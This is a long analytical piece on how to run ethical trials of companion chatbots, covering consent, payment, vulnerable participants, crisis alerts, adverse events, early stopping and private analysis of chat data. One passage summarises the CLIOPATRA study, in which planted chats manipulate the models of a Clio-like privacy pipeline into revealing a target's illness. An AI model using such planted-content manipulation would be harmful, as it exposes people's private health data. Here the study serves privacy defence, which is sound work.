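> We are studying how different versions of a companion chatbot affect people's feelings and relationships. A computer will choose your version at random, and when the study ends we will tell you which one you had. The chatbot is a machine, and it will tell you so if you ask. You may become attached to it. You may want to talk to it more than you planned, or see less of other people. In an earlier four-week study, people felt sadder about the conversations ending as the last week came. We don't know how long such feelings last. On 30 June we will switch the chatbot off, and we can't give it back to you. If losing it would be hard for you, we ask you not to join. You can leave at any time, and we will pay you for the days you have done. Software will scan all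 your messages for signs of danger. Three members of our team may read the messages it flags, and they will read one in every hundred of the others. The companies listed below will process your messages but may not use them to train AI. We ask you to leave out other people's names. You can ask us to delete your chats and answers until 31 July. After that we will publish averages that include your answers, and we can't take your answers out.

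The consent form's list of companies matters because several may handle a single conversation. In the study of Day, a Google model planned each session from the participant's whole chat history, an Anthropic model wrote the replies, and two other firms provided the hosting and the database. Researchers should also check that participants understand the form. A question such as "What will happen to your chatbot on 30 June?" tests this better than a box marked "I understand".

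### Who agrees, and for how much

Even a perfect consent form changes who takes part. In a Stanford-led trial, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness, but they started with far more people than they randomized.

| Stage | People | Share of those screened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users screened | 7,900 | 100% |
| Met the usage criteria and would give up AI for $40 a week | 2,895 | 37% |
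| Invited to the first survey | 1,250 | 16% |
| Randomized | 625 | 8% |

The main text of the paper doesn't explain the drop from 2,895 to 1,250, or show how many people met the usage criteria but turned down the $40. These refusals can't bias the comparison between the arms, because they came before random assignment, but they do limit who the result applies to. Suppose that 40 percent of heavy users would accept the offer, and that stopping lowers loneliness in that group by 0.10 standard deviations. The average reduction among all heavy users would then be 0.04 if stopping does nothing for the other 60 percent, and 0.16 if it lowers their loneliness by 0.20.

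Stopping AI use could have a larger or smaller effect on people who would refuse $40 a week to do it than on people who would accept. People who rely on AI most may want more than $40, and they may also have the most to gain from a break. But people who already wanted to cut down would be glad to take the money, and stopping may do more for them than for contented users. To find out, researchers could offer randomly chosen amounts, such as $40, $80 or $160 a week, and see whether the effect changes as higher offers bring in more reluctant people. They would then pay everyone the highest rate, so that nobody earned less for being willing to accept a lower offer.

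The *Belmont Report* treats payment as undue influence when it is excessive or improper, and notes that an ordinary sum can be too much for someone especially vulnerable. Participants in the Stanford trial could earn $80 for two weeks without AI, plus $22.25 for surveys. That seems fair for an inconvenience that most people can end by using AI again. The same sum would be more troubling as payment for a lonely, indebted person to risk becoming attached to a companion chatbot.

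The way researchers pay participants can matter more than the amount. If one lapse on the thirteenth day costs a participant the whole $80, she has a reason to hide it, or to carry on when she ought to stop. Paying $5.71 for each completed day would cost no more and would weaken both temptations. Anyone who leaves because of distress should also keep what she has earned.

### Children, people in crisis and friends

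Researchers who study children normally ask a parent for permission and the child for agreement. The *Belmont Report* asks them to respect a child's refusal unless the study offers a therapy that the child can't get elsewhere. Requiring a parent's signature can be a problem in trials of companion chatbots, because a girl who tells a chatbot that her father hits her can't safely ask him to sign a consent form. The report calls for an adult who is likely to understand the child's situation and act in her interest, so an ethics board should be able to accept permission from another adult where the law allows it. Researchers should tell parents what the trial involves without showing them the chats, and should tell teenagers beforehand in which cases they would break confidentiality.

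The British trial of warm chatbots admitted only adults, and the youngest participant in the DeepMind trial was 18, so neither can show how teenagers would react. The first trials with teenagers should test limits on companion chatbots, or safer versions of them, with those who already use them, instead of introducing them to those who don't.

People in a psychiatric crisis may be unable to weigh a consent form. In *Intensive home treatment for patients in acute psychiatric crisis situations*, researchers randomly allocated patients at first contact to intensive home treatment or usual care. They asked for consent once the patients had stabilized, at most three weeks after intake. Both groups received professional care in the meantime, but an unproven companion chatbot is not professional care.

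*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (2022) randomized patients without asking them first, because a trial limited to people who agreed to outreach would have shown little about its effect on everyone else. Patients could decline the help, but those offered an online skills course harmed themselves more often than those offered nothing extra. A company that randomly offers a wellness feature to distressed users should consider that even an offer of help can do harm.

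Friends and partners can't choose whether a user talks about them to a chatbot. One user told Day how exhausted her partner was, and the paper includes part of the conversation. She reviewed and approved the excerpt, but she couldn't consent on her partner's behalf. Researchers bear more responsibility if they choose the topic. Akbulut and colleagues had participants explore their boundaries with a particular person in their lives, so participants were bound to share private details about that person.

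Asking for consent from everyone mentioned in the chats would make things worse. For example, a man would learn from the request that his sister had discussed his arrest with a chatbot. Researchers should instead remove names before anyone reads the chats, collect no data about third parties that the trial doesn't need, and paraphrase or invent examples when they publish.

### Taking data back

Participants should be able to decide separately whether to leave a trial and whether to withdraw their data. Someone may want to stop talking to the chatbot but let the researchers keep her answers, which would help them detect harm. Akbulut and colleagues let people remove all their data, including the questionnaire and the chats, by replying to a message with a tag, and one person did. In *Power of Words* (2025), participants thought they were helping to study general experiences with chatbots.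 The researchers then revealed that they had been studying how chatbots draw out private information, and offered to delete the data, but no participant asked for this.

When no participants ask for their answers to be deleted, it may be that nobody minded, but people may also be too embarrassed to ask or may not bother. Researchers would learn more by asking everyone to choose between "keep" and "delete", with neither preselected. They should report how many people in each arm chose deletion, because a warm chatbot will look safer than it is if the people who grew most attached to it delete their answers out of shame.

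Deleting a participant's data also means deleting copies and summaries of it. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots a memory by having another model summarize each conversation, including the user's emotions and personal facts. Deleting only the chat would leave much of the private content in the summary. And if researchers have made the data truly anonymous, they can no longer find one person's answers to delete them.

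Once researchers have published an average, they can't withdraw one person's contribution to it, and trying to do so can expose her. Suppose 100 people have an average loneliness score of 5.00. One of them withdraws, and the researchers publish a corrected average of 4.96 for the remaining 99. Anyone who knows that she left can calculate

100 × 5.00 − 99 × 4.96 = 8.96

and conclude that she scored about 9 out of 10. The researchers should therefore delete her record but leave the published average alone, and tell participants before they join that this is what withdrawal will mean.

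## How can participants be protected while a trial is running?

Consent isn't enough to justify assigning people to a chatbot that researchers suspect is harmful. A lonely woman might gladly agree to use a companion chatbot for a month, but it could still be wrong to give it to her if the researchers expect it to make her lonelier.

Many medical researchers would ask whether the trial has equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which arm is better for participants. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a researcher with a hunch may still run a trial if experts as a group disagree, because the result could settle the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues could fairly claim equipoise for their British trial of warm and cold chatbots, because some earlier work suggested that AI companionship reduces loneliness, while other work suggested it could cause emotional dependence. A trial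 of a chatbot that encourages delusions in people with psychosis would lack equipoise, since no serious expert expects that to help them.

The uncertainty has to be about the overall balance of good and harm. After the British trial, researchers planning a similar one know that warmth increases attachment over a month, but they can still be unsure whether warmth does more good than harm over a year.

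The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that requiring equipoise confuses research with treatment. A doctor owes each patient the best available care, but a researcher isn't the participant's doctor. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials take doses that can't benefit them, and few people object if the risk is small, the knowledge is worth having and the volunteers understand what they are doing. This view suits most chatbot trials better than equipoise does, because their participants are not patients. It would allow researchers to assign people a month with a chatbot that may leave them slightly sadder, but not with a chatbot they suspect of making people suicidal. Equipoise still matters when people join a trial to get help, as someone with depression might.

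Researchers can avoid much of the risk to participants by changing only some people's chatbots, and only to a version they think is safer. For example, among people who already talk to a warm companion chatbot every night, half could carry on as before and half could get a version that flatters them less. Nobody would be exposed to more of the suspected harm than they had already chosen. The trial would also test whether the less flattering version makes people less lonely.

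Such a trial can't show what the warm version does to newcomers. Suppose a year of warmth makes a user 2 points lonelier because she loses touch with friends. Removing the warmth for a month might reduce her loneliness by only half a point, since friendships take time to mend, so the trial would detect only a quarter of the harm. If she misses the old version, the safer one might even seem harmful. The trial also can't test a chatbot warmer than any already in use, though a company may be about to release one. And researchers can be wrong about which version is safer. In the suicide-prevention trial, people offered an online skills course harmed themselves more often.

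### Before the first conversation

The simplest protection is to turn away people at high risk. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. But these are the people critics of chatbots worry about most. If a chatbot harms only them, a trial that excludes them will show no harm, and the company may then release the product to everyone.

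Screening can also remove a large part of the sample. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a crisis procedure for their company's wellness chatbot, Sona. Of 624 American adults, 13 percent reported that in the past two weeks they had had thoughts of hurting themselves or of being better off dead. In a second group of 650, all with symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5 percent did.

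Many of these people may not have been in immediate danger. In the first group, 22 of them later answered a clinician's questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Fifteen said no to every question, and none of the other seven was thinking of suicide at the time. The 22 may not be typical, because the clinicians failed to reach most of the people they called. Still, a trial could use the questionnaire to decide whom a clinician should interview, and exclude only people in current danger. It could admit the others after a lower-risk group had finished safely. That would take longer and cost more, but it would produce evidence about people at higher risk.

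Pilots let researchers find problems they didn't foresee. In Akbulut and colleagues' 119-person pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they instructed it not to catastrophize or project emotions onto the user. They then ran further internal pilots to check that this had worked. A safety fix has to go into every arm, because otherwise it becomes part of what the trial compares. Akbulut and colleagues report changing the instructions in every arm, but the published instructions for the control chatbot don't include the new wording. If the control chatbot ran without it, the arms differed in emotional tone as well as in personalisation.

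Before the main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people try their steered chatbot at doses of warmth and coldness up to 1.5. They then limited the trial to doses between −1 and +1, partly because stronger steering had lowered the model's scores on standard tests.

Testing a chatbot before a trial doesn't reveal every problem. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the developers of a generative version of Woebot tested it with up to 42 invented users and found that it gave no diagnoses or clinical advice and used no offensive language. In the trial that followed, the researchers recorded four instances of undesirable behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking.

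### Who answers an alert?

Participants in the British trial could press a "Report Harm" button in any conversation to end the session and alert the researchers. They used it only for technical problems, which is mildly reassuring. But the button works only for people who recognize that something is wrong and want to stop, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may do neither. Kirk and colleagues also debriefed participants every week, with educational material suited to whether they had been discussing their emotions or politics.

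Software can send an alert without waiting for the participant to ask for help. Sona's system did this when a participant reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. In the second group, it also did so when a language model found signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation. A questionnaire alert immediately showed the participant a crisis line number and notified a team of clinicians. The first available clinician took the case and phoned the participant. If the participant answered, the clinician assessed the danger, helped write a safety plan if necessary, and could call the emergency services.

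| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Average time before a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Longest time | 54 minutes | 58 minutes |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly but failed to reach most people. They added text messages for the second group, and 28 of the 98 successful contacts in that group were by text. One participant didn't respond to calls, emails or texts at first. A month later, after another alert, the participant answered a text and described a concrete plan for suicide. The clinician asked the county crisis service to check on the participant, and police made contact in person.

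Clinicians never reached 56 people in the first group, but 48 of them talked to Sona again. Researchers could therefore use the chatbot to pass on a message from the clinician. They should also ask participants beforehand how they want to be contacted. Some of the people Glasner and colleagues interviewed were surprised to hear from a human, even though they remembered the app's warning that this might happen.

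The system could also respond late, because the language model read each conversation only after it had ended and the clinicians didn't work at weekends, when 8 of the 50 conversational alerts arrived. In a test on conversations that experts had labelled, the model flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 that were clearly safe. The test left out ambiguous conversations, so the model probably makes more mistakes in practice.

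Researchers need to budget for this work. The second group generated 284 alerts in 30 days. At that rate, a month-long trial with 2,000 similar people would produce about 870 alerts, or 29 a day.

A good crisis response can also hide the harm that a trial is meant to detect. Suppose a warm chatbot makes twice as many people suicidal as a neutral one, but clinicians help all of them. The two arms might then end with the same average depression score. Researchers should therefore report the number of alerts and clinical contacts in each arm. If one arm has no chatbot, researchers should compare only alerts from questionnaires that everyone fills in.

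### What counts as an adverse event?

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it leads to death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Researchers usually also judge whether it was related to the treatment and whether they had expected it.

These categories come from medical trials and miss some of the harm a chatbot might do. Someone who stops taking antidepressants on a chatbot's advice has been harmed even if she never goes to hospital. A chatbot trial should therefore list other events in advance, such as stopping treatment, new suicidal thoughts or a rise of at least 5 points on a depression scale. It should also record dangerous replies that hurt nobody.

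Few trials protect their participants well. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined an adverse event, and only two had a formal process for monitoring them. One was the Therabot trial, in which clinicians supervised the chatbot's responses and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice.

Trials of older digital treatments have the same weakness. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues found in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, an estimated 6.7 percent of people got worse, though some of them would have done so without the app. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* covers 23 completed trials. Sixteen mentioned adverse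 events somewhere, but only six reported them in the paper with the main results.

Even the trials that report how many participants had adverse events are hard to compare. In *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults*, a review of online programmes for people with chronic illnesses, the share ranged from 2 to 11 percent. Only two studies specified how bad a questionnaire score had to be to count as an adverse event.

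Researchers should record every adverse event, including those that seem unrelated to the chatbot. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations, whose researchers had judged only 29 of the events to be related to the treatment or the trial. Such judgments are often guesses, but researchers running a randomized trial can estimate the chatbot's effect more reliably by comparing the arms. If 40 of 1,000 people with a warm chatbot stop seeing their therapist, compared with 20 of 1,000 with a neutral one, the warm chatbot probably caused about 20 of those decisions, though researchers can't tell which ones.

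### When should a trial stop early?

Someone has to make that comparison early enough to act on it. In large medical trials, a data monitoring committee does this, typically a few clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the result. The committee sees the outcomes for each arm, but the researchers running the trial do not, so that early results can't influence how they treat participants or analyse the data. The committee can recommend changing, pausing or stopping the trial. A company testing its own chatbot should agree in advance to switch it off if the committee says to.

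A committee that checks the data repeatedly has more chances to mistake a random difference for a real effect. Suppose a trial gives 1,570 people a warm chatbot and 1,570 a neutral one, then compares their loneliness. The committee checks the data when half of the participants have finished and again at the end. Each time, it divides the difference between the arms by its standard error to get a number called z. If it applied the usual threshold of 1.96 both times, the chance of such a mistake would rise from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

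The O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent by setting a much stricter threshold for the first look at the data. With two equally spaced looks, the z-score threshold is 1.977 × √2, or about 2.80, at the halfway point and 1.977 at the end.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 785 | 1,570 |
| Standard error (in standard deviations) | 0.050 | 0.036 |
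| Threshold for z | 2.80 | 1.98 |
| Difference needed (in standard deviations) | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Halfway through, the arms must differ by twice as much as at the end to cross the threshold. The final threshold is barely higher than 1.96, so the early look reduces statistical power very little.

This strictness makes sense for benefits. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, and a company could use an exaggerated benefit to sell its chatbot to millions of people. Rules for harm are often looser, because waiting for firm proof exposes more participants in the meantime. For example, the committee might stop the trial halfway if z for harm exceeds 1.645. If the warm chatbot makes people lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, this rule would stop the trial halfway 63 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent under O'Brien–Fleming. If the chatbot has no effect, the rule would still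 stop the trial halfway 5 percent of the time. Researchers who stop a trial under this rule should therefore report that they stopped to protect participants, and that the trial did not prove the chatbot harmful.

If a trial stops at the first hint of loneliness, researchers can't learn how much loneliness the chatbot causes. They can reasonably require strong evidence before stopping for small, reversible harms that participants have agreed to risk, and treat serious events differently. Suppose three people using the warm chatbot go to hospital after harming themselves, and nobody using the neutral one does. Chance alone would put all three in the warm arm one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the warm chatbot caused the harm. The committee should still pause the trial and read the conversations, which might show the chatbot encouraging self-harm.

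Interim looks also affect the timetable. If everyone starts a four-week trial on the same day, they will all have finished before the committee sees any final scores. Running the trial in two waves takes longer, but it lets the committee use the first wave's final scores to protect people in the second.

### No serious events among 2,000 people

A trial with no serious events can still leave room for a dangerous product. If the true risk to each person is p, the chance that none of n people has an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

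(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a harm occurs in none of a trial's 2,000 participants, its risk could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. That would be 150,000 people among 100 million users.

The calculation should count only people who used the version being assessed. In the British trial, about 800 people had a relationship-seeking chatbot, so even if none of them came to serious harm, the risk could be nearly 0.4 percent. In a 119-person pilot with no serious harm, the risk could be as high as 2.5 percent, so pilots can find common faults but not rare, serious harms. The rule also assumes that researchers know what happened to everyone. A participant may leave because she is in hospital, so researchers should contact those who drop out.

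### When the chatbot goes away

Ending a trial may also harm participants, as the rise in sadness in the last week of the British trial suggests. Kirk and colleagues closed the trial with what they call off-boarding, in which they explained the aims of the research to all participants and gave them resources on relationships between people and AI. About 93 percent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but those who enjoyed it may still have missed it badly once it ended.

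The trial can't show how long the sadness lasted, because the team took its final measurements on the last day. A follow-up would have been practical, since the same team surveyed participants in its single-session study about a month after their conversation. Researchers should check on participants a week and a month after access ends, and offer a call to anyone who is struggling. They could also test gentler endings by randomly assigning some people to taper off over the last two weeks. A farewell conversation should stay optional, as it was in the British trial, because some people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

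Akbulut and colleagues invited questions in their closing message, but neither that message nor the longer debriefing they published lists a crisis line or any other source of support. Their participants had spent one session on a time when someone hurt them, and the last one planning a difficult conversation with someone. Many would have had that conversation after the trial ended, when they could no longer talk to the chatbot about how it went.

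## How can outcomes be analysed without exposing private conversations?

To find out whether a warm chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers need to know the average loneliness in each arm of the trial and how much the scores vary. They don't need to know how lonely any one participant is or what she told the chatbot about her marriage. But a trial can easily produce a file containing each participant's scores and conversations, and several kinds of people might misuse it or let it leak.

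Company staff may be able to open conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) mentions that a few employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can do so for purposes such as enforcing its rules. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let other companies review chats without users' consent. An outside researcher might recognize a participant or lose a laptop that holds the data. Hackers can steal whatever a company or university keeps, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI has warned that storing logs for longer raises the risk of a breach. Courts can order a company to hand over logs. Even someone who sees only the published tables can sometimes work out a participant's answer by subtraction.

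### Why removing names isn't enough

Suppose Ada, an invented participant, never types her name, but her chats reveal her job (shared by one adult in 1,000), her town (one in 500) and the fact that she has twins (one in 100). If these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three in a country of 50 million adults is

50,000,000 / (1,000 × 500 × 100) = 1

Language models have made it easier to identify people from anonymised text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted with professionals. The script for the largest group included a promise that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a model with web search could often find the published paper a scientist was describing, which narrowed down who the scientist was. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a first pass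 over all 1,250 transcripts produced confident guesses at the identities of 124 people, or 9.9 percent, before checks for false matches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues also identified some of the interviewees, along with pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News, with few false matches.

Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they talk about work they have published. A man's chats about his divorce may match nothing on the web, but his ex-wife would recognize them, and she may be the person he least wants to read them.

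### What a court can demand

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including deleted chats, because news organizations were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company was still storing some data from April to September. If a researcher had run a trial on ordinary ChatGPT accounts that June and promised that deleted chats would be erased within a month, the court order would have made that promise impossible to keep.

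The plaintiffs in the copyright litigation against OpenAI asked for 120 million chat logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), but later tried to avoid handing over even those. The magistrate judge ruled against it, holding that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, because identifying details would be removed and a protective order restricted the logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026), and in March the magistrate ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The research on re-identification weakens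 the magistrate's argument that removing identifying details protects users, so their privacy now depends mostly on the protective order.

Courts can also expose one person's chats. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to make public the ChatGPT conversations of the teenager who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reported that the judge set a date of 8 December and allowed only narrow redactions. Few trial participants will be involved in a case like this, but some will divorce, sue an employer or fight for custody of a child, and a court could expose their chats too.

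Researchers should therefore tell participants in the consent form that a court might order the provider to keep their chats or hand them over, and shouldn't promise that nobody outside the team will ever see them. Researchers can also reduce the amount of data available to hand over. OpenAI says that the retention order didn't cover its enterprise and education accounts, or business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, whose messages it never stores.

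US researchers have a further protection, the Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose a participant's identifiable, sensitive information in any legal proceeding without the participant's consent and makes that information inadmissible as evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the government must issue a certificate for federally funded research that collects such information, and may issue one for other research on request. According to *Privacy Protection*, a page from NINDS, one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), qualifying NIH-funded studies have received certificates automatically since 2017. The protection never expires. It also covers data without names if there is even "a very small risk" that someone could deduce who the participant is, as there is with most chat logs.

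However, a certificate covers only information "created or compiled for purposes of the research". That includes Ada's answers to a loneliness questionnaire and the copy of her chats that the researchers compile. It probably doesn't include the provider's own record of chats she would have had anyway. A court might therefore get those chats from the company even though the university is forbidden to disclose its copy. Researchers would have a stronger claim to protection if participants used separate accounts created only for the trial.

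### One participant's data

The safest data are those that nobody ever holds in readable form. Suppose a university compares a warm and a neutral version of a commercial chatbot, with 1,000 people in each arm, and Ada is in the warm arm. A private pipeline could handle her data like this:

| Step | What happens | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A computer draws "warm" for Ada and gives her a random study code | The university knows her name and code; the provider knows her account, code and arm |
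| Survey answer | Ada enters a loneliness score of 7 on her phone | Only Ada |
| Labelling | A language model checks her chats for any mention of cancelling plans with a friend, and records "yes" | The provider, which already has the chats |
| Encryption | Her phone encrypts the 7, and the provider encrypts the "yes" | Nobody else |
| Summing by arm | A protected program adds both to the warm arm's totals | Nobody |
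| Minimum group size | The program deletes any total based on fewer than 20 people | Nobody |
| Release | The program adds a little random noise, so that no one person's data can change the result much, and publishes the totals | Everyone |

Totals are enough for the main analysis. Leaving the noise aside, suppose the program reports these:

| | Warm | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
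| Sum of loneliness scores | 5,200 | 5,000 |
| Sum of squared scores | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The averages are 5.2 and 5.0, so the warm chatbot appears to add 0.2 points. The variance in each arm is

(sum of squares − n × average²) / (n − 1)

which is about 4 in both. The standard error of the difference is √(4/1,000 + 4/1,000), or 0.09. Someone with all 2,000 individual scores would get exactly the same result. To adjust for loneliness at the start of the trial, researchers need three more totals per arm: the starting scores, their squares, and each person's starting score multiplied by their final one.

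Researchers who have only these sums can't explore the data. For example, they can't calculate a median or check whether a strange result arose because a few people misread the question. They have to decide in advance which totals they will need, as they should for the main outcomes anyway.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

The pipeline is a form of federated analytics, which computes statistics on data that stay on users' devices. Only encrypted or aggregated results leave the devices. Values from different devices can be summed using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives a server the sum without revealing the individual values.

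Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe have loneliness scores of 7, 6 and 8, and two separate organizations each run a server. Each person's phone picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to server A. The phone then subtracts that number from the person's score, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the answer to server B.

| | Score | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 | 62 | 45 |
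| Ben | 6 | 18 | 88 |
| Chloe | 8 | 91 | 17 |
| Total, keeping the last two digits | 21 | 71 | 50 |

The servers then share only their totals. Since 71 + 50 = 121, and the last two digits are 21, they learn that the three scores add up to 21 and average 7. Server B can't tell anything about Ada from the number 45. If her score were 0, her phone would have sent 45 whenever it drew 55, and if her score were 10, whenever it drew 65. Every score has exactly one random number that leads to 45, and all random numbers are equally likely. (The range has to be larger than any possible total, so a real trial would use much bigger numbers.)

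If the two organizations combine their records, they can recover Ada's score by adding 62 and 45. They should therefore have different owners and preferably no reason to help each other. A university and a privacy charity would be a better pair than two subsidiaries of the chatbot company.

Dropouts can also make the sum wrong. If Chloe's phone loses its connection after reaching server A but before reaching server B, the totals become 71 and 33, and the servers get 4 instead of the correct 13 for Ada and Ben. The servers have to compare lists of who reported and remove Chloe's 91 before adding. A method that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017 needs only one server. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its answer and the other subtracts from its own, so the secret numbers cancel in the total. If a phone drops out, its secret numbers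 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the phones give each other pieces of their keys beforehand, so the remaining phones can help the server remove the uncancelled numbers.

None of this recovers Chloe's answer or removes the bias that dropout can cause, so the servers should at least publish how many people in each arm answered. The servers also can't detect whether a faulty phone has entered a score of 5,000. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh designed in 2017, addresses this by requiring each device to prove that its hidden number is within the allowed range.

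### Sealed hardware

Secret sharing works well for sums but is far too slow for running a large language model over thousands of chats. Engineers use secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, for that. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't look inside. The processor can also sign a record of which program is running in the enclave, so a phone can check the program before sending it any data.

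*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that analyses private data inside enclaves. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process them. A key service, also in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google's language model Gemma then labels each upload separately, and the system wipes the model's working memory before the next one. Another program counts the labels and adds noise before anything leaves the enclave. Google has used the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app, without seeing any transcripts. The code is public, and phones upload data only if the list of permitted programs appears in a public log.

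Users still have to trust the chip maker, AMD or Intel, to have built the hardware properly and not to be working with Google. Someone independent must also read the public code. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet stop leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted message or the time a program takes to run. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes the encrypted uploads on time.

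As the paper describes it, the system limits what anyone can learn from a single upload, but not from all of a person's uploads together. This matters particularly for trials, because someone who sends a survey every day for four weeks makes 28 uploads, which together could reveal more about her than any single one. Google was planning to group uploads by person. Until a system does so, a trial should have each phone combine its owner's answers and send them once.

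Google's approach protects Recorder users because their transcripts are on their own phones. A chatbot provider usually has the conversations on its servers already, and sending an encrypted copy to an enclave doesn't remove the original. In a chatbot trial, federated methods mainly protect what the provider doesn't have yet: survey answers, phone data such as how often Ada rings her sister, and the link between these and her account. That link is worth protecting because a company that knew which of its users were loneliest could offer them a companion subscription on a bad night.

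Anthropic tells people who take part in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. Connecting what people feel with what they do could produce valuable research, but trial participants should know about it before they answer.

Researchers can keep chats from an AI provider by running an openly available model on their own machines. Their university then has to protect the conversations from its own staff, hackers and courts.

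### Letting a model read the chats

A provider that holds the chats can at least avoid having people read them. Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, has a language model summarize each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or users. A second model describes each remaining group, and a third removes any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

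In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right broad topic. In a privacy test based on 5,000 real conversations, a model found private details in about 10 percent of the raw chats, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. That model had been right 98 percent of the time on a separate test, so it could have missed some private details.

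*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could get around these layers. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom could learn the person's illness in up to 65 percent of cases by planting chats designed to manipulate the models. The attacker was almost never wrong when confident. The model that checks for leaks missed major ones.

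Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an attacker wouldn't know when a study was taking place, and that planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous number of conversations. Anthropic also had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from published results, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn of a study in advance.

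Anthropic's argument is reasonable for studies of all its users, but a trial would lose much of that protection because participants know its dates and researchers analyse every participant's chats instead of a small sample. An attacker would have to enrol, perhaps several times, which is harder than opening free accounts but still feasible. A trial should therefore publish only counts of fixed answers, such as how many people in each arm mentioned cancelling plans, and no descriptions written by a model. Researchers who need descriptions could use the system presented in *Urania* (2025), which builds them from keywords with a mathematical privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

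Fixed answers are also better evidence. Anthropic warns that its tool groups the same data differently each time it runs, and tends to describe conversations as worse than they are. A model asked what went wrong in each conversation will find something wrong in all of them, so the possible answers must include "nothing".

### Errors that nobody can inspect

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool to analyse about 250,000 conversations each without seeing them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could compare the model's answers with the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic did not give a group at Oxford any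 of the answers to one question because it suspected that poor wording had made them unreliable.

The Oxford group was studying how people feel while they use Claude, which is close to what well-being trials aim to measure. Anthropic has published figures for how accurately the tool identifies topics, but it has not validated the tool's judgments of users' emotions in the same way.

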